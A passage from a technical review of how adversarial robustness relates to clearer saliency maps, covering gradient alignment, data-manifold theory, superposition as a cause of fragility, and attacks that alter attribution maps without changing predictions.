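$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla f(x)|}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2},$$

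which is large when the saliency map resembles the image. For a linear classifier $f(x)=w\cdot x$ that predicts by the sign of the score, the gradient is $w$ and the two quantities are equal:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}=\alpha(x).$$

If $w=(3,4)$ and $x=(2,1)$, the score is 6 + 4 = 10 and the length of $w$ is 5, so the distance to the boundary and the alignment are both 2. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.8, −0.6), where the score is zero. Whatever the weights, the distance cannot exceed the length of $x$, about 2.24, and it reaches that limit only when the weights are proportional to $x$. The saliency map of the linear classifier most robust at an image is therefore a copy of that image, apart from scale and sign.

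The distance and the alignment are no longer equal if the score includes a constant term. The distance rises to 3 if the score is $w\cdot x+5$ and falls to 1 if it is $w\cdot x-5$, while the alignment stays at 2.

Near any typical input, a deep ReLU network's class score equals $x\cdot\nabla f(x)$ plus a similar offset, which comes from the network's bias parameters. The distance to the boundary also depends on the difference between two class scores, whereas a saliency map usually shows the gradient of only one. The gradient may also change between the input and the boundary.

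Etmann and colleagues tested the relationship between alignment and robustness on networks trained with different penalties on the size of the loss gradient. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness. On handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off at about the point where the offset began to dominate. For individual images, the two were strongly correlated on the digits but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. Alignment may therefore help explain why one network has clearer maps than another, but a clear map of a photograph is not evidence that the network's prediction for that photograph is robust.

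Alignment is also an imperfect measure of clarity because it depends on the pixel encoding. For example, a black pixel encoded as zero adds nothing to $x\cdot\nabla f(x)$, even if the absence of ink there is important.

### Gradients along the data manifold

Classifiers that agree on every realistic input can have different gradients. Suppose all realistic inputs lie on the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1). At each point on that line, the three linear classifiers below all give the same score, such as 10 at (2, 1).

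| Weights | $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary from (2, 1) | $\ell_\infty$ distance | Share of the squared gradient that points off the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 2 | 1.43 | 20% |
| (4, 2) | 2.24 | 1.67 | 0% |
| (5, 0) | 2 | 2 | 20% |

These classifiers perform equally well on the training data but differ in robustness. The most robust against changes of limited $\ell_2$ size is (4, 2), whose gradient points along the line of real cases.

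Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, generalise this idea to curved manifolds. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that run along the data manifold at $x$. Let $u$ be random Gaussian noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ the part of it perpendicular to the manifold. A model is off-manifold robust to degree $r$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\le r,$$

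and it has on-manifold gradient alignment to degree $r$ if

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla f(x)-P\,\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\le r.$$

The first ratio compares the output's sensitivity to off-manifold noise with its sensitivity to all noise. The second is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the ratios become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. A very small change $u$ moves the score by $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$, and the average square of that movement is the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient. If the noise is only off-manifold, only the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes. For the weights (3, 4), the part along the line is (4, 2) and the part off it is (−1, 2), so both ratios are 5/25, or 0.2. With larger noise, the manifold's curvature matters and the ratios can differ.

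This kind of robustness is relative. A model with $r=0$ can still be very sensitive to changes along the manifold.

The next result concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives each class its true probability for the input. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

Each gradient on the right points in the direction that makes the image more typical of one class. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same kinds of background, the background contributes equally to every class and cancels out. This leaves the part of the image that carries information about the label, which Srinivas and colleagues call the signal. They conclude that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies along the signal manifold. True class probabilities are undefined off the data manifold, so the argument relies on a slightly noisy version of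 the data that covers the whole input space.

The account applies to real networks only if robust training makes them off-manifold robust with respect to the signal, which Srinivas and colleagues leave as a hypothesis. Their main argument is that a penalty on the gradient has two parts. Reducing the slope along the manifold makes the classes harder to tell apart, while reducing it off the manifold does not worsen the fit to the training data. This argument is rigorous for linear models. They also assume, without proof, that people find gradients meaningful exactly when they lie along the signal manifold.

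The account does not explain why the maps are often sparse. Many attacks limit the $\ell_\infty$ size of a change, so they can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. This can move a linear score by up to $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Resisting such attacks means keeping that sum small, which favours the weights (5, 0) in the table. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, using an objective closely related to adversarial training. As the amount of data and the number of neurons grow and the attacks shrink, the solutions approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among all such classifiers, this one minimises the average sum of absolute gradients plus a measure of complexity.

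Their proof assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input region, so it does not apply to data on a thin manifold. Sparsity and alignment with the manifold can also conflict. For example, the weights (5, 0) are sparse but point partly off the line. Neither theory covers the network's internal features. Overlap between these features, known as superposition, is another proposed cause of fragility.

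### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested their hypothesis on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with a gradient penalty, random noise or adversarial examples, and varied the strength of each method. To estimate the manifold, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and reconstructs it. The autoencoder gave them 128 on-manifold directions at each image, out of 3,072 possible ones. They then compared how much the output changed when they altered images along these directions versus perpendicular to them.

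They also needed a measure of perceptual alignment. They compared each gradient with the change that a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, would make to render the image more probable. A standard measure of visual similarity scored the match. All three training methods produced the same sequence as their strength increased:

- **Weak robustness:** The network is accurate but more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones, and its gradients look noisy.
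- **Bayes-aligned robustness:** Off-manifold sensitivity has fallen below on-manifold sensitivity, the network is still accurate, and its gradients match the diffusion model's changes best.
- **Excessive robustness:** The network also ignores on-manifold changes, its accuracy drops steeply, and the match gets worse.

Accuracy and alignment declined in the same way on a 64×64-pixel version of ImageNet when robustness was excessive, so more robustness does not always mean clearer gradients.

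The diffusion model is an imperfect stand-in for the Bayes-optimal classifier, because its changes include the background, which the optimal classifier's gradient should leave out. The comparison is therefore a better test of whether gradients follow the data manifold than of whether they follow the signal. A separate experiment tested the second question by placing an irrelevant letter "A" above or below a handwritten digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

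The artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues does not fit the middle regime. Its faint features vary continuously and carry information about the label, so changing them moves an input along the data manifold, and a classifier that learns to ignore them loses accuracy.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) applies the manifold account to the search for counterfactual explanations. Its method measures distances between images using the internal features of adversarially trained networks, which steers the search towards realistic changes.

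### Training for clearer gradients

If robustness makes gradients clearer, training for clear gradients might also make a network robust. Gradient penalties produce both clearer gradients and robustness, but this isn't evidence that one causes the other, because a smaller gradient directly limits how much a small change in the input can alter the output. Etmann and colleagues note the same problem with a penalty that would reward alignment, since part of it would also shrink the gradient.

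Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoid rewarding small gradients. They add a term to the classification loss that depends only on the gradient's direction:

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla f_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\Big)$$

The target direction $g(x,c)$ points from the image $x$ towards class $c$. In the simplest versions, it points to an arbitrary image of that class, the nearest image of that class, or the average of all images in the class. Another version takes the direction from a diffusion model. Training uses no perturbed images.

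The resulting networks were much more robust than ordinary ones and about as robust as adversarially trained ones. They did better than adversarially trained networks when data were scarce. Adding the term to two existing forms of adversarial training raised robustness by up to 2.24% and 5.25%. This is good evidence that robustness and clear gradients each promote the other, at least when the target directions lead towards real images. Other training that makes maps look sensible may not have the same effect.

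Explanation-guided training penalises a network when its explanation departs from a guide, such as an outline of the object drawn by a person. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines this with adversarial training. The explanations come from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activation maps of a convolutional layer and adds them into a heatmap. The guide is the greyscale version of the image, so no one has to draw it.

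On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, the full method's accuracy under attack was 98.23%, compared with 38.51% for ordinary training. Removing the guide lowered it only to 97.34%. On wildlife photographs from one camera location, removing the guide slightly raised accuracy under attack, from 42.40% to 42.82%. Most of the robustness therefore came from the rest of the method, which includes adversarial training and a term that keeps heatmaps steady under attack.

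The guide had more effect on the explanations. At the same camera location, removing the highlighted regions lowered the network's confidence by 58.44 points with the guide and 37.73 without it. But keeping only the highlighted regions also lowered confidence by 52.12 points, compared with 15.02 for an ordinary network, so the heatmap left out much of what the network used. A greyscale guide marks a bright sky as important whether or not it helps identify the animal. Guides drawn by people worked better, raising accuracy on an unfamiliar collection of photographs from 39.04% to 45.44%.

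*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME to find features that look irrelevant or unstable, then masks them and penalises the network's sensitivity to them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent attacks rose from 44.06% to 71.41%. The method also includes adversarial training, so this comparison does not show how much LIME contributed. The paper's theoretical bound on the size of a successful attack omits the gradients of the suspect features, but an attacker can still change those features, and many small gradients can add up to a large effect.

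### Training on unrelated images

Adversarial training does not stop a network from being confident about images that belong to none of its classes. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, address this with a method called RATIO, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_i}L(x+\delta,y)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_o}L(x+\delta,\text{uniform})\Big].$$

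The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second trains the network to give every class the same probability on a large collection of unrelated photographs, even after an attack has altered them to raise the network's confidence. An earlier method, ACET, combines the second term with normal training on the labelled images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack ($\ell_2$ limit 0.5) | Average confidence on unrelated images |
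|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 39.1% |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon_i=0.25$ | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| RATIO, $\varepsilon_i=0.25$ | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

ACET training never attacks the labelled images, yet it raised accuracy under attack from zero to 52.3%. Augustin and colleagues think the network learns to ignore misleading features in unrelated images and then does the same for its own classes. This fits the view that much of a network's fragility comes from how it behaves away from the data, although unrelated photographs are different from off-manifold noise.

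A visual counterfactual is the image within a fixed distance of the original that gives the highest confidence in a chosen class. For an ordinary network, the search for this image adds noise and reaches high confidence immediately. For a RATIO network, confidence tends to rise only after recognisable features of the chosen class appear. RATIO did not improve calibration on the original classes, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for adversarial training alone.

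### Readable maps and faithful maps

A saliency map can look convincing without describing the network. An edge detector, for example, outlines the object in a photograph, as a good saliency map might, but does not use the classifier at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this problem. The parameter randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps from before and after. The data randomisation test compares the network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. If a map hardly changes, it contains little information about what the network has learned.

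Changing a linear model's weights changes its gradient but would not change an edge detector's output. Guided backpropagation produces sharp pictures by discarding negative signals on the backward pass. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists it among the methods that proved insensitive to both the model's parameters and its training data.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes that conclusion. Its tests use images with two objects, only one of which determines the label, so a map that traces everything visible will also highlight the wrong object. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. The result of a randomisation test therefore depends on the task. Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

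Another weakness of plain gradients is that they can change while the classifier's probabilities stay the same. The probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding $100x_1$ to every score leaves them unchanged but adds 100 to the first pixel's gradient in the map of each score. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) credits Srinivas and Fleuret with showing in 2021 that such changes can be arbitrary, and maintains that robust classifiers resist them because adversarial training depends on gradients. But adversarial training uses gradients of the loss, which this change does not affect. A robust network's map of a single class score is therefore open to the same manipulation, although a map of the difference between two scores is not.

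Apart from this ambiguity, a noisy gradient may accurately describe an ordinary network. In the table of linear classifiers, each of the three sets of weights exactly explains its own classifier. Adversarial training produces a different network, whose clearer gradient does not explain the original network.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured several properties of saliency maps separately on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). The table shows their results for plain gradients, with ordinary training first and adversarial training second.

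| Data set | Accuracy | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Output-side instability (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

The Gini index measures sparsity. It is zero when every pixel has equal weight and approaches one when a few pixels have nearly all the weight. The faithfulness test removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how quickly accuracy falls. Adversarial training also improved input-side stability on all three data sets. When random noise left the prediction unchanged, the adversarially trained network's maps changed less than an ordinary network's.

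Output-side instability is the change in the map divided by the change in the network's output scores. Adversarial training increased it on every data set, for both plain and integrated gradients. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a cost of adversarial training, because the map may change noticeably when the output hardly does. However, the ratio can also rise because the output has become steadier. If noise changes a standard network's map by 20% and its output by 0.1, the ratio is 2. If it changes a robust network's map by 10% and its output by 0.02, the ratio is 5, although both the map and the output are more stable.

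Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal activation maps during adversarial training reduced output-side instability from 13.12 to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10.

The researchers also showed plain-gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that, based on the explanation, they trusted the model's classification. The average was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for those with the blurring layer. Trust rose by about half with adversarial training, while measured faithfulness rose slightly on one data set and fell slightly on the other.

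## Superposition as a shared cause of opacity and vulnerability

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack and makes its gradients clearer. One proposed reason is that ordinary networks are both fragile and hard to read because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions (neurons). A feature here is a property that the network detects in its inner layers, such as fur or a wheel, rather than an input such as a pixel.

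The hypothesis assumes that each feature has its own direction in a layer's activations. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the activations are $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$. A later layer can read the strength of feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is called interference. It would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular to each other, but a layer with $N$ neurons can have at most $N$ such directions.

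Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair has an overlap of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so all three values are correct. But if all three features are present at strength 1, they cancel and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input.

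The first neuron in this example responds to all three features, so its activity alone does not show which of them is present. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

### How small overlaps add up

Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.1 in the harmful direction moves the target's reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0, without changing the target feature. If the shifts had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the reading would typically move by only about 0.1. A network can suppress interference of that size with a negative bias, which keeps the output at zero until the reading passes a threshold, but a threshold suited to ordinary inputs may not stop a coordinated attack.

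The attacker's advantage depends on the norm. If no feature can change by more than 0.1, changing only the target moves its reading by 0.1, while changing all 101 features moves it by 1.1. The gain is smaller under an $\ell_2$ limit. Shifting the other 100 features by 0.1 each is a change of length 1 and moves the reading by 1.0, but a change of the same length to the target alone moves it just as far. The best combination of that length moves it by 1.41.

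The overlaps can also make a faithful saliency map look noisy. The gradient of the target's reading is 1 for the target and 0.1 for each of the other features, so half of the squared gradient falls on features unrelated to the target.

### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Each stored feature has a weight vector of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing this sum by 20 gives the number of features per dimension.

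Gorton and Lewis first varied superposition by training 30 networks on data of different sparsity, ranging from every feature always being present to each being present 10% of the time. Networks trained on sparser data stored more features per dimension and were more vulnerable to attacks that changed the input by 10% of its average length. With another attack, from earlier work, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. However, vulnerability dipped when networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis expect this to obscure the link between superposition and vulnerability, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to exploit.

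The next experiments varied robustness through adversarial training. With data sparsity unchanged, this reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. However, the robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition, so how features overlap may matter as well as how much.

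For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could vary only robustness, because they had no way to control superposition in a real network. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a combination of a few directions $d_i$ from a large learned dictionary:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=\sum_i z_i d_i$$

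Training typically minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second keeps most of the $z_i$ at zero. Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature. Gorton and Lewis used one version that keeps only the 8, 16 or 32 largest values of $z_i$ instead of applying a penalty.

Gorton and Lewis compared ImageNet networks trained against attacks of different sizes. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. However, a robust network's activations might vary in fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

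Attacks also activated more dictionary features. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under the weaker fast gradient sign method.

### Predicting attacks from overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which the correct label is known even after an attack. Each input lists the evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, with $m<k$, and then computes a score for each class. The $\ell_2$ attack that most effectively raises the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$ is

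$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s),$$

where $W_e$ holds the weights that compress the input and $w_c$ is the direction in which the network reads class $c$. The attack changes the evidence for an unrelated class in proportion to that class's overlap with $w_t-w_s$.

Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. On its own this is weak evidence, because in a linear network the formula is simply the gradient, which the attack follows. The researchers' other experiments are more informative:

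- When $m=k$, the network gave every class a perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any attack size tested.
- When they kept $m$ fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily.
- When they kept one class's direction perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs alone.

The task also suggests why an attack made for one network often works on another. With seven classes in two dimensions, 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the inputs were independent, 33% when inputs came in correlated pairs, and 98% when correlations linked all the classes in a ring. Stronger correlations made different networks arrange their features more similarly, so the same input changes exploited the same overlaps.

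Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer before the output. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the scores of uninvolved classes. One attack that changed a prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a 2-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a 10-dimensional one. Some of this difference is due to geometry, since an attack has few directions to move in when there are only two dimensions. The narrowest network was also much less accurate, at 59% compared with 89%.

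Networks without a narrow layer showed a similar pattern. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. But attacks also succeeded where class overlaps predicted little about them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but do not claim it is necessary.

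### Counting effective features

If adversarial training works by reducing superposition, it should do so in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this by running sparse autoencoders on layers of trained networks. For a layer with $N$ neurons, they calculated each dictionary feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and used the entropy of these shares to define the number of effective features per neuron:

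$$\psi=\frac{1}{N}\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares count as 4 effective features. If one has a 97% share and the others have 1% each, the four count as 1.18. In a layer with two neurons, $\psi$ would be 2 in the first case and 0.59 in the second. Bereska and colleagues define superposition as $\psi$ above 1. In toy models, their measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

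Adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in some cases and increased it in others. On pictures of digits and clothing, it as much as doubled the number with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% with ten. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every digit task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in deep layers rose as much as fourfold. The researchers suggest that networks with spare capacity add features for defence, while networks without it have to reduce the number they use.

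This may be compatible with the ResNet18 result from Gorton and Lewis, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is a much harder task than CIFAR-10. The measures also differ, since the entropy of the shares does not depend on the angles between features. A layer that goes from 0.3 to 0.6 effective features per neuron still has room to keep all its features perpendicular. The results therefore count against the rule that robust networks always have fewer features, but they do not show that overlap is harmless. They also make it less likely that robust networks have clearer gradients simply because they have fewer features.

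### The steps of the causal claim

The idea of a shared cause combines several claims, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Real networks contain overlapping features | ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 dimensions, so some class directions must overlap | Direct measurements in earlier layers, where the true features are unknown |
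| Attackers can combine small overlaps into a large error | The arithmetic, and the compressed networks of Stevinson and colleagues | Evidence from image classifiers beyond the output layer |
| Less overlap makes a network more robust | Toy experiments by Gorton and Lewis and Stevinson and colleagues | An experiment that changes only the overlap in a real network |
| Adversarial training reduces overlap | Toy networks and ResNet18, from Gorton and Lewis | An explanation of the increases in features that Bereska and colleagues found |
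| The same overlap makes networks hard to read | The geometry of neurons that respond to several features | A test of whether people understand a network better when its features overlap less |

### Fragile features in the data

Gorton and Lewis chose their title as a reply to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced adversarial examples to the data. They argued that images contain faint patterns that help predict the label, but that a small change to the image can reverse these patterns. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them.

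The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used training images altered so that a network put them in the wrong class. Each image was then relabelled with that class. A picture of a dog with faint changes, for example, might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the faint changes must have contained information about real cats.

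Gorton and Lewis offer another interpretation, which they did not test. If an attack works by activating combinations of features that the network uses to recognise real cats, a new network trained on the altered images could still learn something about cats.

The two accounts are compatible, and artificial examples show that each kind of vulnerability can occur alone. In the task from Stevinson and colleagues, the evidence for a third class is irrelevant to which of two other classes has more evidence, yet changing it can make the network confuse those two, solely because of overlap. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones, a linear classifier gives every feature its own weight and compresses nothing, but an attacker can still reverse the weak features.

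Both causes may operate in an image classifier. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust if its direction is perpendicular to those that decide the class, and fragile if it overlaps with them. Reducing overlap in a real network without changing the data would help show how much each cause contributes.

### The case that neurons already have one main job

Late in 2026, several researchers questioned whether superposition is what makes networks hard to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence, much of which came from the image classifier InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. With later improvements in architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

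Cammarata also estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. Some neurons seem to have unrelated jobs only because their original job has expanded. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

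Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron contributes the name "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

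If these findings hold up, superposition is a poor explanation for why individual neurons seemed unreadable, and the case for a shared cause is much weaker. Networks could still be hard to understand because of their size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

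The explanation of adversarial attacks is less affected, because features can overlap outside the neurons. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a shared vector called the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in this stream but not in the neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that even perfectly separated features would have to interact through low-dimensional projections, which forces the connections between them into superposition. For example, Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from a stream with 4,096 dimensions.

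The evidence for clean neurons also comes mainly from strong activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in a Qwen model to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations therefore matter little on ordinary text, but an attacker can coordinate many small shifts that would be harmless separately. Lewis co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 paper on superposition and attacks.

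Another objection is that the interference formula assumes features add up like vectors. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained vectors that steer a language model towards a particular task when added to its activations. Two of these vectors worked well separately, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated task. The formula may therefore fail for large changes to the activations. It should be more accurate for very small changes, where a network is nearly linear, but a small adversarial change to the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers.

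## Small input changes that alter the explanation but not the prediction

An attacker can aim at a network's explanation instead of its prediction. Starting from an input $x$, the attacker looks for an $x'$ that satisfies

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon,\qquad h(x')=h(x),\qquad \phi(x')\ \text{far from}\ \phi(x),$$

where $h$ gives the predicted class and $\phi$ the attribution. In a targeted attack, $\phi(x')$ must also be close to a map that the attacker has chosen. Some attacks keep every class score almost constant, so a person who monitors only the network's confidence sees nothing unusual. The network's parameters stay the same throughout. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) demonstrates the opposite attack, which changes the prediction and preserves the explanation.

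Attacks on explanations matter most when people act on the explanation. For example, a doctor might use a saliency map of a tissue image to decide where to take a biopsy. If an attack makes the map highlight the wrong place, the doctor may take the biopsy there even though the model's diagnosis is correct.

### The maximum of two numbers

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ gives a simple example of such an attack. When the input moves from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01), each feature changes by only 0.01 and the output stays at 1.01.

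| Attribution method | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |

The gradient attributes the output entirely to the larger feature, so the attribution switches completely when the other feature becomes larger. Integrated gradients switches too, because the larger feature stays larger along the whole path from the baseline. Shapley values barely change. At the first point, feature 1 increases the output by 1.01 if it is added first and by 0.01 if it is added second, which averages to 0.51. Feature 2 increases the output by 1.00 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, which averages to 0.50.

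The result for integrated gradients depends on the baseline. A baseline of (0, 0) lies on the line $x_1=x_2$, where the slope changes. With a baseline of (0.5, 0), the attribution moves only from (0.51, 0) to about (0.49, 0.02), because most of both paths lies in the region where $x_1$ is larger. Averaging slopes along a path therefore gives some protection against small input changes, but not for every baseline.

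A ReLU network has the same weakness on a much larger scale. Sarpong and Commey describe its score as piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. A small step across a border barely affects the score but can change the attribution. For any one ReLU network, the change in the gradient is limited because the network has finitely many pieces, although Sarpong and Commey describe the possible change in the attribution as arbitrarily large.

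### The first attacks on image classifiers

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) introduced these attacks in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. Using 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly, they attacked three attribution methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. One attack lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest. Another moved the attribution map's centre of mass as far as possible. A third concentrated importance in a region the attacker chose. In one photograph of a truck, the third attack moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck.

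They measured how much each attack changed the explanation by the overlap between the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after the attack, and by the rank correlation of all pixels. The first two attacks lowered both measures far more than random noise of the same size, without changing the predicted label. Integrated gradients was the hardest explanation method to attack.

Even random noise that changed each pixel by 8 brightness levels left, on average, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000. This is partly because the measure is strict: the maps kept roughly the same overall shape. The shift in the maps' centre of mass agreed better with what people could see.

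The researchers also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating how much each training example contributed to it. They used a network that distinguished roses from sunflowers. The attack changed 200 test images by up to 8 brightness levels. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after the attack were almost uncorrelated.

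Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map almost freely. Their attack minimises

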